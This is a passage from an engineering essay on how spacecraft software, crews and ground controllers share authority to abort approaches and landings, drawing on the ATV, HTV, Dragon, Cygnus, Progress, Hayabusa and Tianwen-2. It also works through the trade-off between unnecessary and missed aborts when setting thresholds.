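The software reflected this limited job. *Space Software Validation Using Abstract Interpretation* (Bouissou, Conquet and colleagues) describes it as having navigation and control but no guidance, the part of a flight program that plans a path. It could estimate the vehicle's motion and hold the vehicle steady during the burn, but it couldn't plan a new approach.

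Leaving out guidance helped keep the program to 15,000 lines of code, about 3% of the main computer's total. Klaus Ludwig, ESA's software manager for the ATV, said it was "small on purpose; the smaller it is, the better you can test it". The program also ran in fixed steps of a tenth of a second, and the same inputs always produced the same result. This made it practical to test the program under all the conditions the engineers thought it might meet.

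ESA sorted the software for its crewed programs into four categories, from D, for ground software with no direct effect on the mission's objectives, up to A, for software that was the last means of saving the crew. The unit's software was the only software on the ATV in Category A, and the first that ESA had ever developed to that standard. It had to meet the stricter standard because the unit could catch a dangerous error by the main software, but no other computer on the vehicle could take over if the unit then failed too.

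A team of about a dozen specialists spent roughly five years on the unit's software. A Danish company, Rovsing, tested it independently, partly by trying to make it fail. Doing the same for the main software would have meant covering more than 30 times as much code.

Even so, one fault went undetected until the last stage of testing. Bouissou and colleagues report that the unit's navigation was numerically unstable, meaning that small rounding errors could grow. Engineers had first tested the calculations on a computer with different precision from the one that would fly, so the problem appeared only when they ran the program on the target machine.

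The developers had also planned to check the program with static analysis, which examines code mathematically for errors without running it, but they dropped the plan because the tool available at the time raised too many false alarms. The later study by Bouissou and colleagues showed that newer tools could check the program, though it used versions written for research and not the flight code. Category A was a demanding standard, but here it relied more on realistic tests than on proof.

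### Hold, Retreat, Escape and Abort

The crew followed the approach on a video screen inside Zvezda, since no window gave a direct view. A Russian radar system, Kurs, gave them separate measurements of distance and speed. They had a panel of 16 buttons and four ways to interrupt the docking:

| Command | What the ATV did | System that carried it out | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Stopped and kept its position | Main computers | Resume the approach |
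| Retreat | Backed up to an earlier hold point | Main computers | Resume the approach |
| Escape | Flew away to a safe distance | Main computers | Another attempt later |
| Abort | Flew away using the collision avoidance maneuver | Monitoring and Safing Unit | Survival mode and a long recovery |

In the rehearsal before the first docking, a Retreat moved the vehicle back from 11 m to 19 m, and an Escape then sent it away from the station (SatNews, 2008).

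Escape and Abort both moved the vehicle away from the station, and ESA describes them as having the same effect, but their consequences for the mission were quite different. After an Escape, the main system was still running and could prepare another approach. After an Abort, controllers had to bring the vehicle out of survival mode, and ESA acknowledged before the first docking that a problem in that mode could make the vehicle very hard to recover. The crew therefore had good reason to use Escape first and save Abort for a complete failure of the main computers or flight hardware.

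If something went wrong more than 20 m out, the crew's main task was to report it, because controllers in Toulouse had much more data and there was still time to use it. Within 20 m, the crew would send an Escape themselves if the vehicle left its corridor or its safety system malfunctioned.

Their authority ended about 0.9 m from the port, some 13 seconds before contact at normal speed. Bob Chesson, who headed ESA's human spaceflight operations, told Clark that an emergency burn beyond that point could do more harm than good because thruster exhaust could damage the station. The limit also allowed for the crew's reaction time.

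### Whether the crew counted as a safety layer

ESA's pages seem to contradict each other about the crew's role. The 2005 page describes crew monitoring as "not an extra layer of safety for the architecture of the ATV itself", but a later page, *Astronaut's role in mission control*, calls the astronauts "an extra layer of safety to existing ones".

Most of the conflict comes from treating the safety requirement as a description of the protection that the station actually had. Engineers had to show that the ATV was safe after two failures without assuming that an astronaut would notice a problem and press the right button. The vehicle even had to be able to dock safely with nobody on the station. Leaving the crew out of the calculation made the requirement harder to meet. In practice, according to the 2005 page, the crew gave extra assurance against failures that the safety analysis had missed.

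ESA was less consistent about the role of people on the ground. On both pages, it counted four layers of safety besides the crew. It described these layers as automatic on the earlier page, but included "surveillance and reactions from flight controllers" among them on the later one. Relying on controllers to react is hard to reconcile with ESA's claim that the vehicle needed no human intervention to stay safe.

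The crew was also only partly independent of the ATV. They could watch the approach and judge it without relying on the limits stored in the vehicle, so an astronaut might still have seen it drifting off line if engineers had loaded the wrong corridor into the monitoring software. But the crew could move the ATV only through its own computers and engines. An Escape needed the main computers and an Abort needed the Monitoring and Safing Unit, so neither button would have worked if both systems had failed.

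## Abort authority on the other station cargo vehicles

The ATV flew itself all the way to contact with the station. Japan's HTV, its successor HTV-X (which first flew in October 2025), the American Cygnus and the first generation of SpaceX's Dragon instead stopped a few meters below the station, where the station's robotic arm caught them. An automatic abort burn protected the station during the approach but could have damaged the arm during the catch, so the software's authority to abort had to end at a planned moment.

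Russia's Progress docks under its own control, as the ATV did. The second-generation Dragon, which replaced the first on cargo flights in 2020, does too.

### Docking and berthing

Berthing is the method that uses the arm. *NASA Docking System Block 1* (McFatter, Keiser and Rupp, 2018) compares docking to a captain tying up a boat without help, and berthing to a large ship that needs a pilot boat. A docking vehicle's guidance system controls its position and speed until it touches the port. A berthing vehicle's guidance system only has to stop it relative to the station, and the arm then captures it and moves it to the port.

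A docking vehicle must keep moving toward the station, so it has less time to abort as it gets closer. McFatter and colleagues designed their docking mechanism for Boeing's Starliner crew capsule to work at closing speeds of 3 to 6 cm per second. At 5 cm per second, the last meter takes 20 seconds.

A vehicle using this mechanism can still abort after first contact, when it stops using its thrusters and drifts while latches connect it to the station. If the mechanism lost power at that point, the vehicle could drift into the station, so the designers added a second set of electronics that can slow the vehicle, open the latches and let it leave for another attempt. If both sets fail, a separate release can free the vehicle, but it works only once. Earlier docking mechanisms relied on the vehicle's thrusters to push the two halves together after contact, whereas a berthing vehicle must have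 its thrusters off at that point.

A berthing vehicle can wait at its last stop. While the HTV held its position 10 m below the station, it could still make an abort burn, and there was no rush to do so. The last useful moment for a burn came just before the vehicle turned off its thrusters and went into free drift, where it no longer controlled its position or attitude.

*NASA ready for Japan's HTV via Flight Readiness Review* (Bergin, 2009) quotes NASA's plan for the first HTV capture. The station would first stop using its thrusters and hold its attitude with gyroscopes. As the arm moved in, a command would put the HTV into free drift and start a 99-second capture clock. An astronaut would then line up the arm with a pin on the HTV and grasp the pin.

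Any thruster firing while the grip closed could knock the pin against the arm. After the arm had taken hold, the HTV's control system would register the arm's pull as an error and fire thrusters to correct it. An abort burn would be worse because it changed the HTV's speed by at least 1.2 m/s. A 10-tonne vehicle moving at that speed has 7,200 joules of kinetic energy. To stop it within a meter, the arm would have to pull with an average force of 7,200 newtons, about the weight of a 730 kg mass on Earth.

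In free drift, the slight difference between the vehicle's orbit and the station's would move it only a few tens of centimeters within the 99-second limit. Any speed left over from its last thruster firing matters more, since 1 cm per second adds up to about a meter in that time. The crew therefore had to confirm that the HTV was holding steady within a small region, the inner capture volume, before it went into free drift.

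The arm could also fail during capture. Switching to its backup electronics normally took 20 to 30 minutes, long enough for a vehicle drifting at 1 cm per second to move 12 to 18 m, which is more than its distance from the station. For the HTV, engineers prepared a faster switch that took about 90 seconds. This was still most of the time allowed for capture, but it would let the crew finish the capture or release a vehicle that the arm had only partly gripped.

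If the catch went wrong, the crew would first back the arm away and, in some cases, also command the HTV to retreat. A harder case would have been an arm that could neither complete its grip nor let go. As a last resort, the pin would then separate from the HTV, according to an astronaut's column published by JAXA, Japan's space agency.

### How people and software shared the HTV's aborts

*Rendezvous Technique of HTV and Evaluation of On-orbit Results*, by Uematsu, Kasai and Ueda (2011), describes two seemingly conflicting requirements: the HTV had to arrive on schedule, and it had to be able to abort automatically and escape even after a catastrophic failure. According to Spaceflight101's *HTV Spacecraft Information*, the HTV carried an Abort Control Unit as well as its navigation computer. The unit's name suggests a role like that of the ATV's Monitoring and Safing Unit.

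According to the documents Bergin quotes, the HTV would abort automatically for "many system failures". The plan required ground controllers to command the abort if the vehicle went outside its trajectory limits or the station had a serious failure, such as losing control of its attitude. On the ATV, by contrast, onboard monitors checked the approach corridor.

According to JAXA's *HTV Operations*, the station's crew could command the HTV to hold, retreat or abort. They had the main responsibility for an abort only when the HTV was within 300 m, Houston had lost contact and the vehicle had left its abort corridor.

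The HTV's safety case relied on the crew in a way that the ATV's did not. From 500 m below the station, the HTV navigated with a laser rendezvous sensor aimed at reflectors on the station. NASA counted crew monitoring as a protection against the loss of one such sensor. The crew watched for a growing difference between the laser sensor's range and a separate range from the radio link between the two vehicles.

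Controllers also had to give a "go" for each burn, although the onboard software calculated its size and timing, according to *H-II Transfer Vehicle Trajectory Planning*. To refuse a burn, they would send the vehicle a burn size of zero. They could do this only for the few burns that the HTV could skip and still coast safely for 24 hours. Skipping any other burn was not safe enough, so stopping the approach at those points required an abort.

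The direction of an abort burn depended on the HTV's distance from the station. Beyond 300 m it would fire against its direction of travel. At 300 m it turned around, which presumably pointed its abort thrusters the other way, and from then on it would fire in its direction of travel. If it had to abort during the turn, it would make no burn.

Drifting was a workable response because a vehicle directly below the station has to keep thrusting to stay there. It is moving too slowly to hold its altitude without thrust, so once its thrusters stop, it falls farther below the station and pulls ahead. The last column of the table assumes an instantaneous burn of 1.2 m/s, a circular station orbit at 407 km and a vehicle that starts at rest relative to the station.

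| Position at the start of the abort | What the HTV does | Position one orbit later |
|---|---|---|
| 500 m below | Burns against its direction of travel | about 39 km ahead |
| 300 m below, during the turn | Makes no burn | about 11 km ahead |
| 10 m below | Burns in its direction of travel | about 20 km behind |

All three paths take the vehicle well clear of the station. The forward burn used close to the station may have had a further advantage, because the HTV's port was at the front and flying forward would take the vehicle away from the rest of the structure.

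The HTV could try again after an abort. It would wait at least 90 km behind the station and make the second attempt 48 hours after the first, at the same time of day so that the crew and controllers could reuse their timeline. It had enough battery power and propellant for three more attempts.

### Cygnus and the first Dragon

SpaceX built Dragon, and Orbital Sciences, now part of Northrop Grumman, built Cygnus. Shull and Peek described the plan for controlling these flights in *NASA Mission Operations Directorate Preparations for the COTS Visiting Vehicles*, written before either vehicle had flown to the station. Each company's control center would run the early part of the flight. At an agreed point on the day of arrival, authority over the mission would pass to NASA's controllers in Houston, who would give a "go" before each major burn or event. The company's controllers would still send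 the vehicle its commands, through Houston and the station.

The crew had final authority during the last approach and capture. They couldn't fly either vehicle by hand, but they could send a few commands, including an abort. A display helped them judge the approach by overlaying the permitted corridor and the vehicle's distance and speed on live video.

Shull and Peek leave out how much the vehicles could do on their own, because the companies treated the details as proprietary. Their paper doesn't give the abort thresholds or a full list of automatic triggers. Flights that went wrong provide a little of the missing information.

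### Dragon's broken-off approach in February 2017

At 3:25 a.m. Eastern time on 22 February 2017, the spacecraft on the tenth regular Dragon supply flight aborted its approach to the station. It was 1,200 m below the station, according to Orbital Velocity's *Dragon rendezvous aborted, next attempt in 24 hours* (2017). NASA's *SpaceX Dragon Rendezvous and Docking Waved Off for Today* (2017) explains that the onboard computers triggered the abort because of an incorrect value in the data on Dragon's position relative to the station.

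The faulty value had come from the ground. NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2017) for that day attributes the problem to a bad state vector for the station (its position and velocity at a particular time) that had been sent up to Dragon. Dragon was also using relative GPS, as the ATV had, to calculate its distance from the station by comparing data from the two vehicles' receivers. Spaceflight101's *Dragon Cargo Craft aborts ISS Rendezvous, New Attempt Thursday* reports that engineers first suspected a mismatch between the state vector and the GPS data.

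In its later review of the supply contracts, the NASA Office of Inspector General traced the problem to an operator error "induced by using an uncertified software tool". NASA had to approve the spacecraft's compliance with 444 requirements, including some on navigation, but a tool outside that process could still give the spacecraft a wrong number. NASA had been worried since 2014 about how well SpaceX documented changes to its software, though an audit in October 2017 found that the company had made significant progress.

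The abort was reasonable even though both the vehicle and the station were healthy. The software had no reliable way to tell which of its inputs was wrong, and steering with the bad state vector could have sent Dragon off course near the station. An onboard check detected a mistake that people had made during the flight. A NASA commentator quoted in GBH's *SpaceX cargo craft fails to dock with space station will try again* (2017) said that Dragon "did exactly what it was designed to do".

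After the abort, Dragon flew a path that set it up for another attempt 24 hours later, half the delay planned for the HTV. Controllers gave the crew on the American side the day off and made the following Saturday a working day instead.

The second approach went normally. Orbital Velocity's *10th Dragon captured at ISS* reports that teams in Houston and at SpaceX's control center in California checked the vehicle at a 30 m hold point. Dragon left that point at about 5:18 a.m. and was in position 10 m below the station by 5:37, moving at about 2 cm per second. Two astronauts watched from the Cupola, the station's large window, beside a panel that let them command a hold, retreat or abort. The arm caught Dragon at 5:44 a.m., according to the *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2017) for that day.

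### The first Cygnus and a mismatch of clocks

The first Cygnus to visit the station made direct radio contact with it at about 1:30 a.m. Eastern time on 22 September 2013, four days after launch. Aerospace Manufacturing and Design's *Cygnus Rendezvous Delayed 48 Hours* (2013) reports that Cygnus rejected some of the station's data because its software didn't expect the values. NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2013) explains that the vehicle's relative GPS couldn't start because its time reference didn't match that of the receiver on Kibo, the station's Japanese module.

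The software seems to have made only part of the decision in this event, which press reports called an abort. It rejected the data, and NASA and Orbital's joint team then called off the approach. Cygnus had not yet begun its final approach, and *Cygnus rendezvous aborted due to data link issue* (Clark, 2013) reports that it passed about 2.5 miles (4 km) below the station.

Relative GPS works only if both sets of readings come from the same instant. The station travels at about 7.7 km per second, so a timing error of one millisecond shifts its apparent position by nearly 8 m. A company update in SpaceRef's *Cygnus In-Orbit Update Thursday, September 26, 2013* (2013) calls the problem a "roll-over discrepancy". The discrepancy probably involved the GPS week counter, which returns to zero every 1,024 weeks. If one receiver allowed for the reset and the other didn't, their dates would differ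 by more than 19 years.

If that is what happened, the size of the error made it safer, because software can easily reject readings that are years apart. With a mismatch of a few milliseconds, relative GPS might have started normally and produced a believable position that was tens of meters wrong.

Orbital wrote the repair, a one-line software patch, within a day, but Cygnus was still delayed by a week. The shape of its orbit ruled out another approach for about 48 hours. Dunn (2013), in *Longer delay for space station delivery mission (Update)*, reports that NASA and Orbital then agreed to wait longer, with a Soyuz due to dock with the station on 25 September.

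Engineers had also noticed processor exceptions, which are errors that interrupt a running program. NASA reported that the team would not upload the patch until engineers understood the cause, and Orbital reproduced the errors on several ground simulators. The team uploaded the patch by 26 September, and the arm caught Cygnus on its second approach on 29 September.

### A passive abort on Progress

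In July 2012, Russia used Progress M-15M, which had already delivered its cargo, to test Kurs-NA, a new version of the Kurs radar that guides Progress and Soyuz to the station. The vehicle undocked on 22 July and approached the station again the next day. According to a NASA statement quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Does the new automated Russian space station docking system work*, a failure occurred as commands were being sent to activate Kurs-NA, "triggering a passive abort".

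In a passive abort, the vehicle stays on a passively safe trajectory and skips the burns that would have completed the approach. This is the safest kind of abort for a navigation failure because it doesn't require precise knowledge of the vehicle's position. Published figures for the distance at which the Progress docking test was aborted range from about 15 km in *Progress docking test aborted after glitch* (2012) to 161 km, but either distance left plenty of room.

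The Christian Science Monitor's *Unmanned Russian cargo ship undocks from space station* reports that engineers traced the failure to lower-than-expected temperatures on the docking system. After they made adjustments, Progress docked on 28 July, five days late. Harding (2012), in *Progress M-15M re-docks to ISS following resolution of Kurs-NA failure*, counts the second attempt as a successful demonstration of the new system.

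Dragon, Cygnus and Progress all broke off their approaches because navigation data was faulty or missing. The published accounts do not describe any of these vehicles heading dangerously toward the station. The flights therefore showed that the vehicles responded safely to bad data, but they were a weaker test of the limits on position and speed.

Unlike with the American vehicles, cosmonauts inside the station can also fly Progress by remote control, using a system called TORU. Controllers checked TORU before a Progress docking in February 2017, according to the *ISS Daily Summary Report*. If the automatic system fails, the crew can try to complete the docking rather than only stop it. That may save a delivery, but the outcome then depends on how well a person can fly a vehicle they see mainly on a screen.

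### Cygnus XL's early engine shutdowns

A preset limit also delayed the first flight of Cygnus XL, a larger version of the vehicle. The spacecraft launched on 14 September 2025. Two days later, while it was still far from the station, its main engine shut down early during two orbit-raising burns.

According to NASA, Northrop Grumman's team soon found that "a conservative safeguard in the spacecraft software settings" had triggered an early warning and shut down the engine. AP's *Northrop Grumman Cargo Ship Reaches the International Space Station a Day Late* (2025) also reports that engineers traced the problem to an overly conservative software setting. Neither account gives the quantity the software measured or the value of the limit.

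The accounts differ on the remedy. NASA says the teams adjusted the length of the burns, while Spaceflight Now's *NG-23* says engineers adjusted the sensitivity of the fault-detection software. They may have done both, and in either case people had to make the change. Changing the burns would work around the limit and keep its protection, whereas making the software less sensitive would change the limit itself, during a flight, on the judgment that the engine was healthy.

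The remaining burns went as planned, and the arm caught Cygnus XL on 18 September, one day late. The early shutdowns were fairly harmless because the spacecraft was far from the station and stayed in a lower orbit than planned while engineers worked out new burns. Shutting down an engine during an abort burn could be much more dangerous, because the vehicle might not get far enough away. A limit that suits an engine during the climb to the station may therefore be wrong for the same engine during an abort.

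### The vehicles compared

The second-generation cargo Dragon docks, so it can't hand over to the arm at 10 m as the first generation did. It has to be able to control its path or back away over the whole remaining distance, and the crew no longer has to catch it. The table covers only the first generation.

| Vehicle | Known automatic triggers | What the crew can do | What the ground can do | Case in flight |
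|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress (docks) | Failure of the rendezvous system | Take over by remote control | Russian controllers run the flight | July 2012: passive abort, docked five days later |
| HTV (berthed) | Many system failures | Hold, retreat or abort | Approve each burn; abort if the vehicle breaks its trajectory limits or the station has a serious failure | – |
| Cygnus (berths) | Not public (proprietary) | Send a few commands, including abort | Approve each gate; call off the approach | September 2013: software rejected GPS data and people called off the approach, caught seven days later |
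| Dragon, first generation (berthed) | Incorrect navigation data; full list not public (proprietary) | Hold, retreat or abort | Approve each gate | February 2017: automatic abort at 1,200 m, caught one day later |

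## Unnecessary aborts, missed aborts and where to set the threshold

In September 2025, software on Cygnus XL shut down a healthy engine, delaying its delivery by a day. A less sensitive safeguard would have avoided the delay, but it might also have let a failing engine keep running. Setting an abort threshold involves the same trade-off between unnecessary aborts, which end attempts that would have been safe, and missed aborts, which let attempts continue when the spacecraft should have stopped.

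A missed abort is easier to recognize afterwards than an unnecessary one, because it often leaves damage. After an abort, engineers can only try to reconstruct what would have happened if the spacecraft had continued, so it is hard to prove that a threshold is too cautious.

### How a threshold trades one error for the other

Suppose an obstacle sensor gives readings that average 0 over clear ground and 3 over an obstacle, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Out of 1,000 descents, 20 are heading for an obstacle, and hitting one always destroys the spacecraft. The software aborts when the reading exceeds a threshold. The last column shows a sharper sensor, whose readings average 4 over an obstacle. At any given threshold, both sensors cause the same number of unnecessary aborts, because their readings over clear ground have the same distribution.

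| Abort threshold | Chance of an obstacle at exactly that reading | Unnecessary aborts | Missed aborts | Missed aborts with the sharper sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 155 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 1.5 | 2% | 65 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 8% | 22 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 65% | 1.3 | 10 | 3.2 |

Lowering the threshold from 3 to 1 prevents nearly all the missed aborts but adds more than 150 unnecessary ones. No setting reduces both errors, because some readings over clear ground are higher than some readings over obstacles. Better information can reduce both errors. With a threshold of 2, the sharper sensor misses as few obstacles as the original does with a threshold of 1, and it causes one seventh as many unnecessary aborts.

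With a threshold of 1, the software aborts 175 descents, 155 of which would have been safe. This may still be a good rule, because if a loss is serious enough to justify aborting at a risk of 0.5%, most aborts will be unnecessary by design. A team therefore can't judge its threshold by the share of aborts that turn out to have been needed.

### Putting a cost on each error

Let *p* be the probability that continuing leads to a loss, *L* the cost of that loss and *A* the cost of an abort. Continuing costs *pL* on average, and aborting costs *A*. Aborting is therefore the cheaper choice when *pL* is greater than *A*, or

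*p* > *A* / *L*

An abort can also be dangerous. If it has a probability *r* of causing the same loss, its average cost is *A* + *rL*, and the rule becomes

*p* > *r* + *A* / *L*

With *r* at zero, a threshold of 0.5% is right if a loss is 200 times as bad as an abort. For the first sensor in the table, that means aborting at a reading of about 1. If a loss were only 50 times as bad, the right threshold would be 2%, which is a reading of 1.5 on the same sensor. If the abort itself carried a 0.3% risk, the 0.5% threshold would rise to 0.8%.

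This calculation is an illustration, and the missions did not report using it. The OSIRIS-REx team, for example, started from the 1% limit on unsafe contact. But any threshold implies a judgment about how bad a missed abort is relative to an unnecessary one.

The hard part is estimating *A*. If the spacecraft will try again, *A* must include the risk of the next attempt as well as the delay and the propellant. Aborting to escape a 0.3% risk makes little sense if the next attempt will carry the same risk. If there is no next attempt, *A* includes everything the current attempt could have achieved. *A* may then be nearly as large as *L*, so continuing can be the better choice even at high risk.

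### The cost of a wave-off at Bennu

A wave-off would not have ended OSIRIS-REx's mission, because the spacecraft could make up to three sampling attempts and the team had a backup site, Osprey. But in Bennu's weak gravity, the exhaust from a wave-off could have disturbed the prime site, Nightingale, and forced the team to move. Burns and Lauretta write that a sampling attempt would probably have changed the surface features that the navigation software had to recognize, and that the next attempt would therefore have had to be at the backup.

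The value of *A* therefore depended on how much worse Osprey was, and the mission's planning board disagreed about that. Most members preferred Nightingale because it seemed to have more fine-grained material. A minority preferred Osprey because they thought any contact would probably collect enough, and because a wave-off was about a tenth as likely there as at Nightingale, where the chance was just under 8%.

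Suppose, using invented numbers, that safe contact at Nightingale gives a 90% chance of a good sample and that moving to Osprey lowers the chance to 80%. If only the sample matters, a wave-off reduces the chance by 10 percentage points and losing the spacecraft reduces it by 90, so the software should abort only when *p* exceeds 11%. If the two sites are almost equally good, as the minority believed, a wave-off reduces the chance very little, and a threshold well below 1% makes sense.

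The majority could accept the higher chance of a wave-off because, by the same numbers, going to Nightingale first gives about an 89% chance of a good sample (0.92 × 90% + 0.08 × 80%), compared with 80% for going to Osprey first.

An insufficient sample would also have been harder to deal with than a wave-off, after which the team would have known that the collector was empty. After contact, mesh would have hidden part of the contents from the cameras, and the planned method of weighing the sample had a 3-sigma uncertainty of 45 g, large compared with the 60 g the mission needed. The team might have had to decide whether to risk a second attempt without knowing if the first had collected enough.

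A threshold near 0.5% is hard to justify by the sample alone if Osprey was clearly worse. If a wave-off lowered the chance of a good sample by 10 percentage points, that threshold would imply that losing the spacecraft was as bad as losing 20 good samples. The real onboard threshold was probably higher, since 0.5% described the total risk for the site. The spacecraft also had value beyond the sample, and is now on its way to another asteroid, Apophis. Even so, the safety requirement may have been stricter than a comparison of expected losses would suggest.

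### Station vehicles and Mars landers

A cargo vehicle can usually return to the station within days, as Dragon and Cygnus did, while a collision could kill the crew. *A*/*L* is then close to zero, and the threshold depends mostly on *r*. Far from the station, *r* is tiny, so aborting on weak evidence is reasonable. Near contact, *r* is higher because an abort burn can itself cause damage. The risk needed to justify an abort rises with *r*, until aborting is more dangerous than continuing. This is why the ATV crew lost their authority to abort in the last meter.

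A Mars lander cannot abort, so *A* does not apply and the lander can only compare landing points. An absolute threshold would be useless, because the lander would have to come down on one of the points within reach even if they all exceeded it.

### Hayabusa's blocked abort

Japan's first asteroid sampling mission, Hayabusa, shows what can happen when an abort rule treats the danger of aborting as a yes-or-no condition. In November 2005, the spacecraft tried to collect material from Itokawa, an asteroid about 500 m long. It had a sampling horn underneath and a solar panel on each side, each about 4.2 by 1.4 m (mission description quoted in Lakdawalla 2005, The Planetary Society). If a panel struck a rock, Hayabusa might not have enough power for the ion engine that was to bring it home.

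The Fan Beam Sensor scanned the area under the panels. If it detected an obstacle, four thrusters under the spacecraft were to fire and end the descent.

JAXA's *Hayabusa Landed on and Took Off from Itokawa successfully* (2005), a preliminary analysis published four days after the landing, gives this sequence for the morning of 20 November:

| Japan time | Height | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5:30 | 40 m | Hayabusa slows from 12 to 3 cm per second, so that a marker it has released falls ahead of it |
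| – | 35 m | It switches from its laser altimeter to a short-range laser range finder |
| – | 25 m | It stops and hovers |
| 5:40 | 17 m | It begins to fall freely, turns to match the slope of the ground and stops sending detailed data, as planned |
| Soon after | under 17 m | The obstacle sensor calls for an abort, but another condition blocks it |
| About 6:10 | surface | First contact, followed by a bounce |
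| About 6:30 | surface | Second contact, after which it settles |
| 6:58 | surface | Controllers order an emergency takeoff |

The sensor had picked up some kind of reflected light. The software began an emergency ascent, but it could carry one out only if the spacecraft's attitude was within a set margin. Hayabusa was outside the margin, so the descent continued. Lakdawalla's *Big News for Hayabusa* (2005) passes on a translated account by the journalist Shin-ya Matsuura, who also reported that the spacecraft was tilted too steeply for the ascent. He wrote that the obstacle reading came while Hayabusa was turning to align with the ground, so this preparation for landing may have left it unable to abort.

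The attitude condition was reasonable because Hayabusa, like OSIRIS-REx, would have moved sideways if it climbed while tilted, and that could have driven a panel into the ground. In the terms used above, *r* was high, which is a good reason to continue despite a warning. But the condition didn't compare the risk of aborting with the risk of continuing. It blocked the abort whenever the attitude was outside the margin, however serious the obstacle was.

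A worse problem was that the software had no complete plan for what to do after the abort was blocked. It did not activate the touchdown sensor, which should have started the sampling sequence. In that sequence, the spacecraft fires a projectile into the ground to throw up material, then leaves within about a second. Hayabusa therefore reached the surface without collecting a sample in the planned way and without a command to leave. Its attitude thrusters kept firing for 15 milliseconds every second, too weakly to lift it off.

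Hayabusa stayed there for about half an hour, until controllers ordered it to take off. They didn't know that it had landed, because the detailed data had stopped at 17 m and it touched down while tracking was passing from a NASA station to a Japanese one. On 21 November they still believed it had never touched down, and they discovered the landing only when they replayed the recorded data.

It's hard to say whether this was a missed abort. JAXA found no serious damage, apart from a heat sensor that might need checking, but concluded that the spacecraft had come to rest on its sampling horn and either its body or the tip of a solar panel. If a panel touched the surface, the obstacle sensor had correctly warned of the kind of contact it was there to prevent, and Hayabusa survived because it touched down at only about 10 cm per second.

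### Switching off the obstacle sensor

After takeoff, Hayabusa went into safe mode, and the team needed two days to restore normal control. By then it was about 100 km from Itokawa. Matogawa, a JAXA executive who was in the control room, describes in *The Longest Day of “HAYABUSA”* (2005) how the team brought it back and began another descent on the evening of 25 November.

This time the team removed the obstacle sensor's authority to abort. The sensor had already interrupted rehearsals with its detection range set as low as it would go, so the team could only accept more unnecessary aborts or ignore the sensor.

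The software kept three reasons to abort:

- the laser altimeter lost sight of Itokawa;
- two of the range finder's four beams failed;
- the spacecraft's tilt relative to the ground exceeded 60 degrees.

The condition on the beams exists because calculating the slope of a flat surface takes three distances. Hayabusa could lose one of its four beams and still measure its tilt relative to the surface, but it couldn't lose two. Spaceflight Now also reported that the new software ignored the obstacle sensor but kept limits on the altimeter, the range finder and attitude.

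During the descent, the sensor detected an obstacle again, but the software ignored it and Hayabusa touched down at 7:07 a.m. on 26 November. A thruster fault had also appeared on the way down, and the spacecraft had continued on a backup system. The fault returned a few hours after touchdown, and Hayabusa went back into safe mode.

Matogawa calls the change an outstanding approach to the problem. The case for it is fairly strong, because a sensor that reports an obstacle on almost every descent gives little information about any particular descent, so its warning should hardly change *p*. An abort had also become more damaging to the mission. Hayabusa had lost two of the reaction wheels that controlled its attitude, each failed attempt used up time and propellant, and the team could not count on many more attempts.

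The safe landing is weak evidence that the sensor was wrong. Even if an obstacle warning meant a 50% chance of losing the spacecraft, Hayabusa would have survived two such landings in a row one time in four. The team's decision was defensible given the limited evidence, and it succeeded. The team later concluded that the projectile had probably not fired on this attempt either, but Hayabusa returned to Earth in 2010 with more than a thousand tiny grains from Itokawa.

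The team had faced a much easier decision earlier that month. JAXA's *Hayabusa's Practice Descent (Rehearsal) on November 4th* reports that the navigation computer detected anomalous information at a height of about 700 m, and controllers on Earth sent the command to abort. The spacecraft was far enough from the surface for them to accept the signal delay, and an unnecessary abort would have meant losing only a rehearsal.

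### Hayabusa2 and its laser altimeter

Japan's next asteroid mission, Hayabusa2, broke off its first touchdown rehearsal at the asteroid Ryugu on 12 September 2018. JAXA had planned for the spacecraft to descend below 40 m and rise again without landing. According to JAXA's *Regarding Touchdown 1 Rehearsal 1*, the spacecraft stopped its descent by itself at about 600 m and began to climb, because its laser altimeter could no longer measure the distance to the surface. Ryugu is very dark and probably reflected too little of the laser light.

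The spacecraft was in normal condition and still far from the ground at 600 m, so continuing for a while might well have been harmless. But a spacecraft without a valid height measurement can't detect when continuing becomes dangerous. The abort did little harm, since the team only had to repeat a rehearsal.

Their response differed from the first Hayabusa team's. JAXA (2018) reports that they adjusted the altimeter's settings and doesn't mention any change to the abort condition. This is like switching to the sharper sensor in the table. If the altimeter works over dark ground, the spacecraft can abort whenever it loses its height measurement without aborting every descent.

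The next descents suggested that the fix worked. *Hayabusa2 mission status* (2020) lists the September rehearsal as aborted and the descents that followed, to 55 m and 51 m to release small landers, as successful. When the team repeated the rehearsal on 15 October, the spacecraft reached 22.3 m, and JAXA (2018) confirmed that the short-range laser range finder worked.

Hayabusa2 aborted another descent by itself in May 2019, at about 50 m, while on its way to drop a marker near a crater the mission had blasted into Ryugu. The team changed its method and placed the marker on 30 May. The aborted descent still had some value because the spacecraft photographed the area from close up while the team was unsure whether it was safe to land there. An attempt that ends early can supply information that makes the next one safer, which lowers *A*.

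### Tianwen-2 at Kamoʻoalewa

China's Tianwen-2 collected its first sample from the asteroid Kamoʻoalewa (2016 HO3) on 5 December 2026. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) calls the asteroid the smallest body any mission has sampled. At a height of 30 m, the spacecraft used autonomous navigation to match the asteroid's rotation and line up with the sampling site. It then descended vertically, collected material with brushes and a gas jet, and flew away. Xinhua gives the time of contact as 11:59 a.m. in Beijing. The Chinese space agency (CNSA) announcement, *天问二号探测器首次成功开展小行星采样*, gives 7:30 a.m., apparently for the maneuver at 30 m.

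According to the mission's overview paper, *天问二号小天体探测任务* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the spacecraft had to handle faults by itself because the signal delay, and the chance that the asteroid would block the radio link, meant that people on Earth could not monitor the sampling in real time. Neither the paper nor the announcement gives abort conditions or thresholds. A successful sampling doesn't reveal them either, since nobody outside the mission can tell how close the spacecraft came to aborting.

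The published plans show how the team kept some decisions for people. Before launch, the team didn't know whether Kamoʻoalewa was a loose pile of rubble or a single hard rock, so they prepared three ways to sample it. Tianwen-2 could hover about 1 m above the surface and reach down with an arm, touch the surface briefly, or anchor itself to it. Zhang and colleagues allowed anchoring only if the ground proved strong enough and its shape suitable. The team tested the approach with descents to different heights before the first attempt.

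CNSA plans more sampling before the spacecraft leaves for Earth in April 2027, if it can do so safely. Losing the spacecraft now would mean losing the collected sample and the planned visit to comet 311P, whereas an abort would give up at most some additional material. By the rule above, that is a reason to abort at a lower risk than on the first attempt, when the collector was empty and time was running out.

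### When the error model is wrong

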